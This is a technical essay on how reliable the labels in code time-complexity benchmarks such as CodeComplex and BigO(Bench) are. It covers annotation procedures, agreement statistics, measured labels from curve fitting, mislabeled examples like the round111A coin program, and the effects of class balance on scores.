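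The fourth core rule, on fixed constants, would make the program O(1). Point 3 would make it unsuitable if the 29 comes from a limit in the problem statement, which it almost certainly does. An annotator can only arrive at O(log n) by labeling the general method instead of the program. A model that applies the guideline exactly will answer O(1) and be marked wrong. The model Baik and colleagues tested answered "exponential", which is wrong on any of these readings.

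This is only one program, but the 700 Java programs in the logarithmic class come from just 10 problems, an average of 70 per problem. If the annotators labeled other solutions to this problem the same way, dozens of labels could conflict with the guideline.

### A test with information about the problem

If some labels depend on the problem statement, models should be more accurate when given it. Baik and colleagues tested this with two versions of ChatGPT. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

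| Model | Java without | Java with | Python without | Python with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 43.1 | 36.6 |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 55.4 | 57.6 | 51.6 | 54.3 |

Baik and colleagues conclude that problem descriptions help, because ChatGPT 4.0 gained 2.2 points on Java and 2.7 on Python. However, they supplied the problem's ID and relied on ChatGPT 4.0 to look up the description on the web. They don't report checking what it looked up. The ID could also have led it to a published solution that gives the intended complexity, or helped it recall one from its pretraining data. In either case, the gain would come from finding the answer rather than from understanding the input.

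The paper attributes ChatGPT 3.5's lower scores to its inability to use the descriptions. That explains why accuracy didn't rise, but not why it fell by 6.6 points on Python, more than twice the largest gain in the table. If an ID that a model can't use changes accuracy that much, a gain of two or three points is weak evidence that descriptions help. ChatGPT 4.0's accuracy on Java without this information is also 54.8% in one of the paper's tables and 59.9% in another.

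A better test would put the full problem statement in the prompt and report accuracy separately for the programs whose labels depend on it. If the statement helps with the reasoning, accuracy should rise mostly on those programs. A similar rise on all programs would suggest that the model is recognising the problem. BigO(Bench) includes the full statement in its prompts, but Chambon and colleagues report no comparison with prompts that omit it.

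### What a prompt has to state

The CodeComplex prompt lists seven possible answers but never defines n. With the problem statement attached, the following additions would cover most of the cases above:

> Measure a number by its value, and a list or string by its length. If there are several inputs, express the growth in terms of the largest; a table with n rows and n columns counts as n² inputs. Analyze the running time for a single test case. Treat an input as constant if the problem fixes its size exactly, but let it grow without limit if the problem only sets a maximum. Count a hash-table operation as O(1).

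The final sentence is a guess, since the guideline doesn't settle this. No such prompt would lead a model to answer O(log n) for the loop from 29 to 0, because that label doesn't follow from the rules.

The BigO(Bench) prompt is more explicit. Under its rules, inputs must have the right data types and must not crash the program, but they needn't respect the problem's other limits, and reading the input doesn't count toward the complexity. The prompt doesn't specify how to measure the size of a number. The required answer is the worst case over "all possible input combinations". Taken literally, this includes hash collisions, which the labels don't account for.

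Chambon and colleagues also tested other prompt wordings. They counted a problem as solved only if the model gave the right time complexity for every solution selected from it, one per complexity class. Replacing big-O with big-Theta, the symbol for a tight bound, lowered the score of QwQ 32B, which reasons at length before answering, only slightly, from 40.3% to 39.9%. A longer prompt with ten steps of instructions lowered it to 31.8%. The same prompt raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B, which answers without reasoning at length first, from 33.7% to 36.1%.

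Chambon and colleagues attribute the fall to overthinking, but the longer prompt may also have caused it by changing the conventions. Its instructions were to assume inputs that cause hash collisions and to treat all arithmetic as constant-time, and the labels reflect neither assumption. A model that followed these instructions would have got some programs wrong even without overthinking. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the prompt changed the conventions and the method of analysis at the same time.

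Conventions also complicate comparisons between models. A model trained on thousands of CodeComplex programs can learn from their labels that reading a table counts as linear, whereas a model given only the prompt isn't told this convention. Some of the trained model's advantage may therefore come from having learned the convention. One remedy is to have each model define its variables before choosing a class. If the answer is "n·m steps for n rows and m columns, so quadratic", a scorer can see that the analysis was right and only the convention differed.

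## Checking human labels and estimating their errors

Even with clear rules about what n measures, an annotator can overlook a loop and assign the wrong label, so benchmark builders usually have several people examine each program. The CodeComplex team did this too, but their accounts of the process differ.

### Who checked the labels

| Account | Annotators | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the paper (2024) | Three of the authors | Majority vote |
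| Main text, December 2024 and November 2025 | Three experts | Each labels independently, then they discuss differences until they agree |
| Appendix, December 2024 | Twelve experienced programmers | One person labels a program and two others check the label (3,803 Java programs) |
| Appendix, November 2025 | Three experienced programmers | One person labels a program and two others check the label (all 9,800 programs) |

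According to the appendix, annotators labeled the programs, and then different experts verified the labels. The Hugging Face page for the earlier Java-only release supports this order.

The 2025 appendix repeats the passage from 2024 with "three" in place of "twelve" and 9,800 in place of 3,803, and Baik and colleagues don't explain the change. Twelve people may have labeled the first Java programs and three may have labeled the rest later, which would reconcile some of the differences. The appendix passage also conflicts with the main text of the same paper, because someone who checks an existing label is not labeling independently.

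The workloads are very different. Judging each of 3,803 programs three times takes 11,409 judgements, or about 950 for each of twelve people. If three people each judge all 9,800 programs at three minutes per program, each person needs 490 hours, or about twelve working weeks. That is feasible, but it would be tempting to save time by giving similar solutions to a problem the same label.

### What each procedure catches

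Suppose three annotators each mislabel 10% of programs, independently of one another. Their majority vote can be wrong only if at least two of them make a mistake, which happens for 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of programs. The share of wrong labels would be slightly lower, since two mistaken annotators may pick different classes and leave no majority.

When three annotators disagree about a program's time complexity, discussion can produce a better label than a majority vote. If only one of them has found an input that makes the program slow, that annotator can show it to the other two instead of being outvoted. But the other two can also talk an annotator out of a correct answer. Discussion won't catch a mistake that all three made, because their labels agree.

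When two people check each label, the remaining error rate depends on the share of mistakes each checker catches. If each independently catches half, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.5%. Independence is harder to defend here because the checkers see the label first. Someone who reads "O(n log n)" and then finds a call to a sorting function may assume the call explains the label and stop looking.

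All these figures get worse if every annotator misreads some of the same programs. In the extreme case, every annotator misreads the same 10% of programs, and each procedure leaves all of those labels wrong. Adding annotators removes careless mistakes much more reliably than mistakes that all annotators make.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Researchers can measure how often annotators disagree by comparing their labels before any discussion. In this invented example, two annotators each label the same 100 programs.

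| First annotator | Second: linear | Second: n log n | Second: quadratic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 44 | 3 | 3 | 50 |
| n log n | 3 | 24 | 3 | 30 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 3 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 44 + 24 + 14 = 82 programs. Some agreement would occur even if both assigned labels at random in these proportions. They would then both say "linear" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of programs, "n log n" for 9% and "quadratic" for 4%, which makes 38% in all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

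κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.82 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.71

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when one class dominates. If two annotators each label 90% of programs linear and 10% quadratic, they would agree on 82% of programs by chance, so an observed agreement of 82% would give a kappa of 0. CodeComplex has seven classes of similar size, so chance agreement is only about 14%, and 82% agreement would give a kappa of 0.79. Cohen's kappa compares two people, so a team of three would average it over the pairs or use a related measure.

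Agreement between annotators is most informative when measured before they compare notes. Once they have discussed their labels to consensus, agreement is complete by construction and doesn't indicate how hard the task was. For *Understanding and Detecting Annotation-Induced Faults of Static Analyzers* (2024), which classifies bugs in code-checking tools, two researchers separately labeled 5% of the cases and reached a kappa of nearly 0.69. They then discussed their differences before labeling more.

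Baik and colleagues describe the annotation without giving a kappa or the percentage of programs on which the annotators first agreed. It is therefore unclear whether the guideline was precise enough for three people to apply it the same way, which classes they confused, and how many labels they changed after discussion. There is also no human score to compare with the models' scores. If experts working alone matched the final labels only 85% of the time, a model that scored 85% would match expert performance.

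In a recheck of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, experts judged whether questions contained errors, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. Chambon and colleagues, who cite this recheck, consider judging whether a question contains an error much simpler than choosing a complexity class. It is therefore risky to assume near-perfect agreement for CodeComplex.

Even a high kappa would not show that the labels are correct, because two annotators who both ignore the running time of a library call can agree on the same wrong label.

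### ChatGPT as an extra checker

Baik and colleagues also used ChatGPT to check the labels. When its answer differed from the label, the annotators examined the program again, looking at edge cases. People made all the final decisions. The paper does not report which version of ChatGPT they used for this, how many programs they re-examined, or how many labels they changed.

In the paper's own tests, ChatGPT 3.5 matched 49.9% of the final labels and ChatGPT 4.0 matched 56.9%. If ChatGPT performed similarly when it checked the annotators' labels, it disagreed with between 4,200 and 4,900 of the 9,800. If 5% of the labels (490) were wrong at that point and ChatGPT disagreed with 60% of those, the annotators would have had to find 294 real mistakes among more than 4,000 programs, about one in fourteen.

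A more selective check is easier to use well. For *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026), two researchers reviewed 564 suspicious entries in a US database of software flaws and confirmed that 434 of them (77%) had the wrong label. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.87. They counted a label as wrong only if the best available evidence contradicted it, not if it was imprecise but defensible.

In the invented CodeComplex example, ChatGPT gives the same wrong answer as the annotators for the other 196 mislabeled programs, so nobody rechecks them. If the annotators correct half of the 294 labels that ChatGPT flags, 147 of those stay wrong, leaving 343 wrong labels in total. ChatGPT agrees with 57% of these, up from 40% before the check. The check removes some wrong labels that might have matched other models' answers, but none that match ChatGPT's. Baik and colleagues then tested ChatGPT on this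 dataset. Later models from the same company may share some of its mistakes and benefit too.

The check probably doesn't explain ChatGPT 4.0's lead over other companies' models that had no training on CodeComplex. The best of those, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 44.2%, 12.7 points lower than ChatGPT. The check alone could create that gap only if about one label in eight unfairly favoured ChatGPT. It could more easily explain a gap of one or two points.

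A disagreement between a model and a label can also reveal a fault in the rules. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this point about annotation with language models, noting that people fill gaps in written instructions with training and unwritten conventions, while a model depends much more on the text. It proposes, among other steps, that people decide what caused each kind of disagreement before anyone revises the rules. Baik and colleagues print five programs that their own trained model got wrong, and they look for the cause in the model each time. The label is the problem for at least two of them, `round111A` and the program that always asks 61 questions but is labeled O(log n).

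### The coin program, step by step

`round111A` is the program that looks for the smallest number of coins worth more than all the rest. Translated from Java into Python, it does the following:

```python
n = int(input())
coins = sorted(map(int, input().split()))
for i in range(1, n + 1):
    taken = 0
    for k in range(n - i, n):
        taken = taken + coins[k]
    left = 0
    for k in range(n - i):
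        left = left + coins[k]
    if taken > left:
        print(i)
        break
```

The two inner loops make i and n − i additions, so every pass of the outer loop makes n. With four coins worth 3 each, the program runs like this:

| i | Value taken | Value left | Additions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 + 3 | Continue |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 + 2 | Continue, because the values are equal |
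| 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 + 1 | Print 3 and stop |

It makes three passes and 12 additions. With n equal coins, it stops once i is greater than n − i, which takes n/2 + 1 passes if n is even. It therefore makes 51 × 100 = 5,100 additions for 100 coins and 101 × 200 = 20,200 for 200, so doubling the input almost quadruples the additions. Sorting takes only about n log₂ n comparisons, which is roughly 660 for 100 coins and 1,530 for 200.

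Coins of equal value require the maximum number of passes. The list is sorted, so once the program has taken more than half of the coins, they must be worth more than the rest. For even n, the maximum number of additions is n²/2 + n, so the worst case is quadratic.

The label doesn't describe a more typical case either. If the coins are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, the program makes 30 passes (3,000 additions) for 100 coins and 59 passes (11,800 additions) for 200. Doubling the input again nearly quadruples the work.

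The problem statement also conflicts with Baik and colleagues' defence of the label, which is that the outer loop repeats the test cases. The class name matches a contest problem reprinted in the blog post *Codeforces Round #111 (Div. 2) A Twins*. That problem's input is one number n and one list of n coins, so there is only one test case, and the rule about judging test cases separately makes no difference here.

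The label does fit the standard solution. The Codeforces user object022 describes it in an unofficial guide to the contest: sort the coins, then take them from the most valuable down until they make up more than half of the total. A program can do this by keeping a running sum:

```python
total = sum(coins)
taken = 0
i = 0
while taken <= total - taken:
    i = i + 1
    taken = taken + coins[n - i]
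print(i)
```

After sorting, this takes about n additions to compute the total and at most n more in the loop, so sorting dominates and the complexity is O(n log n). object022 notes that an O(n²) sorting method is also acceptable. The problem allows at most 100 coins, so even the quadratic program finishes almost instantly, and the annotators could not have spotted a mistake from the time limit.

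The annotators may have labeled the problem instead of the program. The paper's main text says they reached a consensus on the complexity of "each problem", and its discussion of limitations says a problem's intended complexity will apply to most of its solutions. But the appendix says they examined each program together with its problem.

The correct label is "quadratic", and the model's answer should have counted as right. This is a serious mistake for a test of reasoning, because `round111A` and the standard solution are the kind of pair that can show when a model only recalls the usual answer. Under the present label, that model is marked right and one that counts the additions is marked wrong. Neither the original checks nor the closer look at the program for the December 2024 paper caught the mistake, and it is still in the published version.

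### Estimating how many labels are wrong

Wrong labels are concentrated among a good model's apparent mistakes, so two faulty labels among five printed failures do not mean that 40% of the dataset is wrong. Suppose 3% of programs have wrong labels, and a model answers all of those programs correctly but matches the label for 90% of the whole dataset. Then three in ten of its apparent mistakes are label errors.

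A better estimate needs a random sample that includes programs on which everyone agreed. If experts fully worked out the complexity of 200 random programs and found ten wrong labels, the estimated error rate would be 5%, plus or minus about three percentage points. If they found none, the true rate would very likely be below 1.5%.

These margins assume that labeling errors are independent, which may not hold here. The 765 quadratic Java programs in CodeComplex come from only 12 problems, or about 64 per problem. If the annotators misjudged one of these problems and gave all its solutions the same wrong label, they would mislabel about 1.3% of all the Java programs. An audit should therefore sample problems first and then check several solutions to each.

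### How wrong labels change scores

Let e be the share of wrong labels in the test set, and a the model's accuracy on the programs with correct labels. Let m be how often the model gives the same wrong answer as the label on the remaining programs. The model's score is then:

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

A perfect model has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e. CodeComplex has 980 test programs. If 5% of their labels are wrong, a perfect model's answers match the labels on 931 programs, and it scores 95%. Error rates of this size would not be unusual. Chambon and colleagues cite estimates of at least 3.3% on average across ten widely used test sets, and about 6.5% for MMLU.

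If two models have the same m, wrong labels narrow the gap between them but don't change their order. The order can change when one model reproduces the annotators' mistakes more often. Here is an example with 5% wrong labels:

| | Accuracy on correct labels (a) | Matches with wrong labels (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 10% | 91.7% |
| Model B | 94% | 70% | 92.8% |

Model A analyses programs better, but model B scores higher. With these values of e and m, B would score higher whenever A's true advantage was less than about 3.2 points. An imperfect model can even outscore a perfect one. With a = 97% and m = 80%, it would score 96.2%, compared with 95% for the perfect model.

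Training on a benchmark's own labels is a likely way to get a high m. Baik and colleagues trained models on 8,820 CodeComplex programs and tested them on the other 980, whose labels came from the same annotation process. If the annotators often labeled the standard solution instead of the program, a model could learn to do the same. The best trained model matched 92.9% of the test labels. Mislabeled programs that it answered correctly therefore make up at most 7.1% of the test set, but any number of the labels it matched could be wrong.

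Image-recognition researchers, whose work Chambon and colleagues discuss, found that larger models had learned more of the systematic mistakes in their training labels. When the researchers corrected the test labels and gave the affected images more weight, a smaller model overtook a larger one.

Chambon and colleagues also tested how wrong labels would affect the ranking of models on BigO(Bench). They changed between 11% and 15% of the time-complexity labels, close to the 16% of their measured labels that differ from human ones, and compared ten models, which form 45 pairs. Replacing the labels with random classes or with the next slower class did not change the order of any pair. Replacing them with the next faster class reversed two pairs. In each test, all the models lost a similar proportion of their score, between 11% and 14%.

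The model rankings were more sensitive to errors in the labels for memory use. Moving about 12% of these labels to the next faster-growing class reversed the order of three of 66 pairs of models, while moving about as many to the next slower-growing class reversed nine. In the second case, some models lost up to 6.7% of their score and others gained up to 5%, presumably because the models that gained already tended to underestimate memory use. A consistent bias in the labels can thus favour some models even if none of them has seen the labels in training.

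## Labels measured by running the program

BigO(Bench) has 1,190,250 programs, about 120 times as many as CodeComplex and too many for people to read. Chambon and colleagues therefore built a tool that runs each program on larger and larger inputs, records how much time and memory it uses, and picks the growth rate that best fits the measurements, without analysing the program's text.

### From an example input to a label

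The tool starts from one example input. Chambon and colleagues illustrate this with a contest program that divides a list of numbers into negatives, positives and zeros. Its example input has the number 4 on the first line and the numbers −1, −2, −3 and 0 on the second. To enlarge this input sensibly, the tool has to treat the second line as a list and the first line as its length.

A language model supplies that information. It reads the problem statement and one solution, then writes a parser that splits the program's input into named variables and a function that turns them back into text. The parser passes if this round trip reproduces the test inputs exactly. Llama 3.1 405B, the best of five models, wrote a passing parser within ten attempts for 58.1% of problems. Repeating the process with other solutions to the same problems raised the figure to 82%. A parser that kept the whole input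 as a single string would also pass, so passing doesn't show that a parser divides the input well. The parser determines which variables the label can contain, although the language model doesn't choose the label itself.

Next, the tool enlarges the variables, one at a time and in combination, to as much as 3,072 times their original size. At the maximum, the list of four numbers becomes a list of 12,288. In the example, raising only the first number doesn't change the running time, because the program reads this number but never uses it. Lengthening the list increases the running time proportionally.

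Increasing two input sizes together shows whether a program's running time grows with their sum or their product. A program that takes n + m steps and one that takes n·m steps both look linear when only n grows. When n and m both double, the first program takes twice as long and the second takes four times as long.

The tool runs each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or harmful code can't damage the computer. It uses standard Python utilities to record running time and peak memory, not counting the memory that holds the input. It repeats each measurement ten times and normally keeps the shortest time, because other activity on the computer can delay a program but can't speed it up.

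The tool then fits a set of candidate curves to the measurements by non-negative least squares. For each curve, it finds the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared differences between measured and fitted times. No coefficient can be negative, since no part of a program takes less than zero time. The tool also adds a penalty that is smaller for simpler curves. Without the penalty, n² + n would always score at least as well as n, because it has an extra term to adjust. Finally, the tool combines the results from all the ways of enlarging the input into one label.

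### Fitting five running times

Suppose a program sorts a list and its correct label is O(n log n). The table below gives invented running times for it at five input sizes. To keep the arithmetic short, each candidate curve h(n) has one coefficient, a, and no penalty applies. The best coefficient is a = Σ t·h(n) / Σ h(n)², where t is the measured time and the sums run over the five input sizes. The last three columns show measured time minus fitted time, in milliseconds.

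| Input size | Measured time (ms) | Residual for n | Residual for n log n | Residual for n² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 | −0.16 | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| 2,000 | 2.4 | −0.33 | 0.21 | 2.03 |
| 4,000 | 5.0 | −0.46 | 0.22 | 3.52 |
| 8,000 | 10.5 | −0.41 | 0.13 | 4.60 |
| 16,000 | 22.2 | 0.37 | −0.14 | −1.41 |
| Sum of squares | | 0.65 | 0.17 | 40.9 |

The quadratic curve is clearly wrong, and n log n fits better than n. But if the last run had taken 21.6 milliseconds instead of 22.2, a change of less than 3%, the sums would be 0.30 for n and 0.41 for n log n, and the program would get the label O(n). The two curves are close because log₂ n rises only from about 10 to 14 between the smallest and largest inputs. As n grows 16-fold, n log n grows 22-fold and n² grows 256-fold.

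Real measurements can be even closer. The documentation for PyPI's *big_O*, a Python package that also fits curves to running times, includes a test of `heapify`, a linear-time function that partly orders a list. The residual is 0.003 for the linear curve, 0.0035 for n log n and 0.012 for the quadratic.

Agenis-Nevers, Bokde and colleagues (2019), in *An empirical estimation for time and memory algorithm complexities*, tested a similar package for R on algorithms with known complexities. In 100 runs of each, it identified bubble sort as quadratic 97% of the time, but a tree-splitting method as logarithmic only 38% of the time. In another example, it classified a quadratic-time distance calculation as n log n. It consistently recognised R's `max` function as linear only for lists of more than about 100 million numbers, because the function finishes shorter lists too quickly to time reliably.

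Counting steps instead of timing them removes the noise. *Empirical Computational Complexity* describes Trend Profiler, a tool for C and C++ programs that counts how often each block of code runs and fits a power of n to the counts. For a standard sorting function on lists of 16 to 64,000 items, it fitted 1.5·n^1.16 comparisons. This curve explained 99.9% of the variation (measured on logarithmic scales), but it has the wrong form. It predicted 68 million comparisons for four million items, but the function made about 43 million. The error was visible in the residuals, which formed a hump instead of scattering randomly. Counting lines would work badly for the Python programs in BigO(Bench), since a line such as `items.sort()` runs once however long the list is.

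No fitting method can always be right, even with exact data. McGeoch, Sanders and colleagues, in *Searching for Big-Oh in the Data*, point out that for any finite set of input sizes, some fast-growing functions look constant. For the five sizes in the table, one such function is

T(n) = 5 + (n − 1,000)²(n − 2,000)²(n − 4,000)²(n − 8,000)²(n − 16,000)².

A function can equal 5 at every tested size but grow as n¹⁰. Few real programs behave like this, but a milder version is plausible. If a program takes 100n + 0.001n² nanoseconds, the quadratic term contributes only 11% of the time at n = 12,000, so a linear fit may look adequate. At n = 10,000,000, the quadratic term takes 100 times as long as the linear term.

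### How accurate and stable the labels are

Chambon and colleagues compared 125 measured time labels and 125 measured memory labels with labels that people assigned. The measured labels matched the human ones for 84% of the time labels and 82% of the memory labels, with confidence intervals of about 78–90% and 75–89%. On harder problems, agreement was 84% for both. The paper doesn't report how many people took part or whether they saw the measured labels first.

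These programs came from the test sets, after filters had removed programs with unstable labels or with syntax trees that were unlikely for their measured class. The rest of the 1.19 million labels are probably less accurate, which matters for anyone who trains a model on the full collection.

The team also checked whether the tool gives the same label each time it measures a program. They ran it 20 times on each of 10,130 programs for time and 10,520 for memory, before filtering out unstable labels. Self-consistency was 91.9% for time and 89.1% for memory. The programs in the human review had already passed the stability filter, so random noise probably explains little of the 16% disagreement over time labels. Most of it must come from causes that rerunning the tool would not change, such as a slow input that the tool never tries or a mistake by the human reviewer.

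Another test used 12,800 attempts by the model Gemma 3 27B to write programs of a required complexity. The tool measured the same programs three times, and any two rounds agreed on about 97% of them. Apart from answers that only swapped the variables, the tool most often confused O(n) and O(n log n), in 114 cases. It confused O(n) and O(n²) in 69 cases, and O(1) and O(log n) in 65.

Sometimes the tool returns no label. For about 84% of problems, it fails on fewer than 30% of the solutions, but for 4.5% of problems it fails on more than 90%. Causes include incorrect parsers and unusual inputs, such as lists nested three deep. The missing labels skew the dataset towards problems with simple inputs.

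The labels also depend on how the tool cleans its measurements. Chambon and colleagues repeated the fitting for the 640 programs in the time-complexity test set, changing one setting at a time.

| Change | Labels that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Keep the first measurement, which includes the interpreter's warm-up | 60.2% |
| Keep terms that contribute little to the running time | 78.9% |
| Remove the penalty that favours simpler curves | 88.8% |
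| Use the longest of the repeated times | 90.9% |
| Use the median of the repeated times | 99.7% |

Because the comparison is with the published labels, it measures how much a setting matters, not which setting is most accurate. Removing the warm-up measurement is easy to justify. The rule about small terms is harder to assess. It correctly reduces n² + n to n² when n is large, but it could also discard the 0.001n² term in a program like the one that takes 100n + 0.001n² nanoseconds.

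### Saving computing time

Measuring every program that the tested models wrote took 180,000 hours of processor time. Running each measurement once instead of ten times reproduces 96.6% of the published time labels and would take about a tenth of the processor time. Even if all the changed labels became wrong, agreement with human reviewers would fall only from 84% to 80.6%.

Testing smaller inputs is a much worse way to save computation. Ten repeats on inputs no more than 32 times the original size take about as much computation as single runs over the full range, but only 44.4% of the labels stay the same. The largest inputs use the most computing time because slow programs take so long on them, which is also why they separate the candidate curves best. Chambon and colleagues caution that repeats still help with noisy programs and with labels that contain several variables. The overall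 figure doesn't show this because most programs belong to a few common classes that are easier to measure.

### Slow inputs that the tool never tries

The tool can only find the slowest of the inputs it tries. Apart from noise and fitting errors, missing a slower input can only make the label understate the program's time complexity.

The slower version of `longest_run`, which has the line `i = i + 1`, shows how this can happen. It takes quadratic time on copies of one letter, but on 1,000 random letters from a 26-letter alphabet, its inner loop runs only about 1,040 times, because the next letter is usually different. Timings on random strings would give the label O(n), and a model that found the slow input and answered "quadratic" would be marked wrong. The faster version would also be labeled O(n), so the benchmark would lose the difference that makes this pair useful.

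The tool enlarges inputs in several ways, so it might well try a string of identical letters. But it is not guaranteed to find a more specific slow input, such as numbers that collide in a hash table. Chambon and colleagues suggest that other input generators, including language models, could find more of these cases. They kept machine learning out of the measuring process because it could bias the evaluation. If a model chose the inputs, the slow cases it missed could cause errors in the labels used to test similar models.

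In the experiments on label errors, changing some of the labels barely altered the ranking of models. A wrong label usually lowers every model's score by about the same amount, so much of the error cancels out when two models are compared. With 15% of time labels replaced at random, the standard deviation of the difference between two models' scores was 0.57 points. It would be 1.52 points if each model had its own set of wrong labels.

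But the experiment changed labels regardless of how hard each program was to analyse. Real errors are more likely where only an unusual input makes the program slow, and those errors lower the more thorough model's score most. The simulations therefore support using the benchmark to compare models that make broadly similar mistakes, but are weaker evidence about a model that analyses worst cases better than the tool does.

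### The interpreter and the input limits

Running a program reveals work that a reader can easily miss. In Python, `sum(chunks, [])` joins a collection of lists and looks linear. But each addition copies everything joined so far, so the total work can be quadratic. A measured label reflects this copying even if nobody knows how Python does the joining.

The label can also change with the interpreter version, so an answer that is correct for the algorithm may not match the measured label. Measured labels are reasonable for testing whether a model can predict performance in Python, but less so for testing whether it understands the algorithm.

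Some theoretical differences are too small to measure. Chambon and colleagues mention a method for merging groups of items that takes O(m·α(n)) steps for m operations. α grows so slowly that it stays below 4 for every input a computer could process, so the curve looks like O(m). The tool also chooses from a finite set of curves, so a program that grows as n³/log n, which isn't in the set, will be labeled with the nearest class that is.

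The tool ignores the input limits in the problem statement because inputs within those limits can be too small to show how a program scales. Larger inputs also let BigO(Bench) label a quadratic solution correctly even when the contest's limits were loose enough for that solution to pass.

But a program may crash or behave differently outside the conditions it was written for. For instance, the slower version of `longest_run` is quadratic in general but linear if the problem's rules ensure that no letter appears more than ten times in a row.

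### Measured and human labels compared

| | Human labels in CodeComplex | Measured labels in BigO(Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 9,800 | 1,190,250 |
| Main cost | Time of expert programmers | Computing time |
| Inputs considered | Any that the annotator thinks of | Those that the tool generates |
| Typical errors | Overlooked costs, or labelling the usual solution instead of the program | Missed slow inputs, or confusion between similar curves |
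| Published check | None on the final labels | 84% agreement with people on time labels |

CodeComplex has no figure comparable to the 84%, so the 84% doesn't show that measured labels are less accurate than human ones. Measuring would probably have done better on the mislabeled coin program `round111A`. That program takes quadratic time even on typical coins, so the tool wouldn't need an unusual input to find the right class.

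Human labelers have an advantage over measurement when a program is slow only on a carefully chosen input, since they can work out that input from the code. They can also explain a label, which makes any mistake easier for others to find. A measured label comes with running times, but these don't show which line made the time grow.

Using both methods on the same programs would expose many errors, because the methods tend to fail for different reasons. If the tool disagreed with 16% of the labels for CodeComplex's 4,900 Python programs, people would have to recheck 784 of them. That is a far smaller share than the ChatGPT check flagged, which was probably over 40% of the dataset. The number to recheck would be higher wherever the two benchmarks define n differently.

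Measuring also makes it practical to test models that write programs instead of classifying them. Each answer is a new program, which the tool can label during the same evaluation. Without the tool, experts would have to analyse thousands of new programs for each model.

### Proving a bound instead

Some static analysers prove limits on how many times a loop can run. A proof covers every input, including slow ones that tests might miss. One way to find such a proof is to add a counter to the loop and look for a relation between the counter and the program's variables that always holds.

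In the faster version of `longest_run`, let c count all iterations of the inner loop. The relation c = i then holds whenever the outer loop begins a new pass:

1. At the start, c and i are both 0.
2. The line `j = i` makes j equal to c, and each inner iteration adds 1 to both.
3. The line `i = j` makes i equal to c again.

Since i never exceeds the length of the string, c doesn't either, and the inner loop runs at most n times in total. With `i = i + 1`, the third step fails, so this argument no longer gives a linear bound.

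An analyser has to find such a relation by itself, and many loops need harder ones. Bounding the loop in Euclid's algorithm, for instance, requires a fact about how quickly remainders shrink. Chambon and colleagues cite SPEED, a 2009 analyser by Gulwani, Mehra and Chilimbi, which found precise bounds for more than half of the loops its developers had seen in practice. Coverage of whole programs can be much lower. If an analyser handled 60% of loops, and success on each loop was independent of the others, it would handle only about 22% of programs with three loops.

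Python makes this analysis harder because an operation's running time can depend on a type that may be set elsewhere in the program. For example, `x in seen` takes linear time if `seen` is a list and constant time on average if it is a set. The analyser also needs a bound for every library function the program calls. Even then, the bound it proves may not be the tight bound a label needs.

Measurement could help show whether a proven bound is tight. If measured running times grow linearly and an analyser proves that growth is at most linear, the linear label is well supported, provided the proof counts the time that library calls actually take. If the best proven bound is quadratic, either the bound is too loose or the measuring tool missed a slow input, which a person can look for.

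## Choosing classes, balancing them and scoring answers

A model's score depends on how many programs carry each label, even if every label is correct. If 41% of a benchmark's programs are linear, a model that always answers "linear" scores 41% without reading any code. Benchmark builders can lower that score by choosing a different mix of programs or by using a scoring rule that gives less credit for giving the same answer every time.

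### How many programs each class has

| Class | CoRCoD (Java) | TASTY (C++) | CodeComplex (Java) | CodeComplex (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O(1) | 143 | 33 | 750 | 791 |
| O(log n) | 54 | 26 | 700 | 669 |
| O(n) | 382 | 787 | 779 | 853 |
| O(n log n) | 150 | 127 | 700 | 796 |
| O(n²) | 200 | 374 | 765 | 657 |
| O(n³) | 0 | 35 | 601 | 606 |
| Exponential | 0 | 28 | 605 | 528 |
| Total | 929 | 1,410 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
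| Accuracy of always answering "linear" | 41.1% | 55.8% | 15.9% | 17.4% |

The CoRCoD column uses the counts from Baik and colleagues. Sikka and colleagues, who created the dataset, list 385 linear programs out of 933, which makes almost no difference. The classes in BigO(Bench) are also uneven. Chambon and colleagues report that 38% of its solutions run in linear time and 20% in constant time, while 47% use linear memory and 25% use constant memory.

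An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the score from always giving the same answer. When Sikka and colleagues tested single surface features, predicting a program's complexity class from its number of methods gave 42.2% accuracy. That is only about one percentage point better than always answering "linear", so this feature is almost useless for predicting the class.

The choice of classes also changes the score a model would get by always guessing the most common class. Sikka and colleagues compared two sets of three classes, and all eight of their algorithms were more accurate on O(1), O(n) and O(n²) than on O(1), O(log n) and O(n log n). Logistic regression, for example, got 81.6% on the first set and 75.5% on the second. Sikka and colleagues relate this to people's difficulty in recognising logarithms. But always guessing the most common class would get about 53% on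 the first set and 43% on the second, and six of the eight algorithms beat that baseline by more points on the second set. A lower baseline also leaves more room for improvement, so neither comparison shows whether logarithms are easier or harder.

### What balance fixes and what it leaves

Balancing the classes lowers the accuracy of always guessing the same class to about one in six and gives the rare classes enough programs to test. Moudgalya and colleagues held out 20% of TASTY for testing, which leaves about five logarithmic C++ programs, so a single mistake lowers accuracy on that class by 20 points.

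Surface features such as length can still predict the class in a balanced dataset. Baik and colleagues argue that CodeComplex is free of this problem because simple classifiers that use such features do badly on it. But their decision tree classified 48.6% of the Java programs correctly, three times what a constant guess would get. They also report that constant-time Java programs average 31.7 lines and a "depth of iterations" of 0.6, compared with 82.3 lines and 5.5 for cubic ones.

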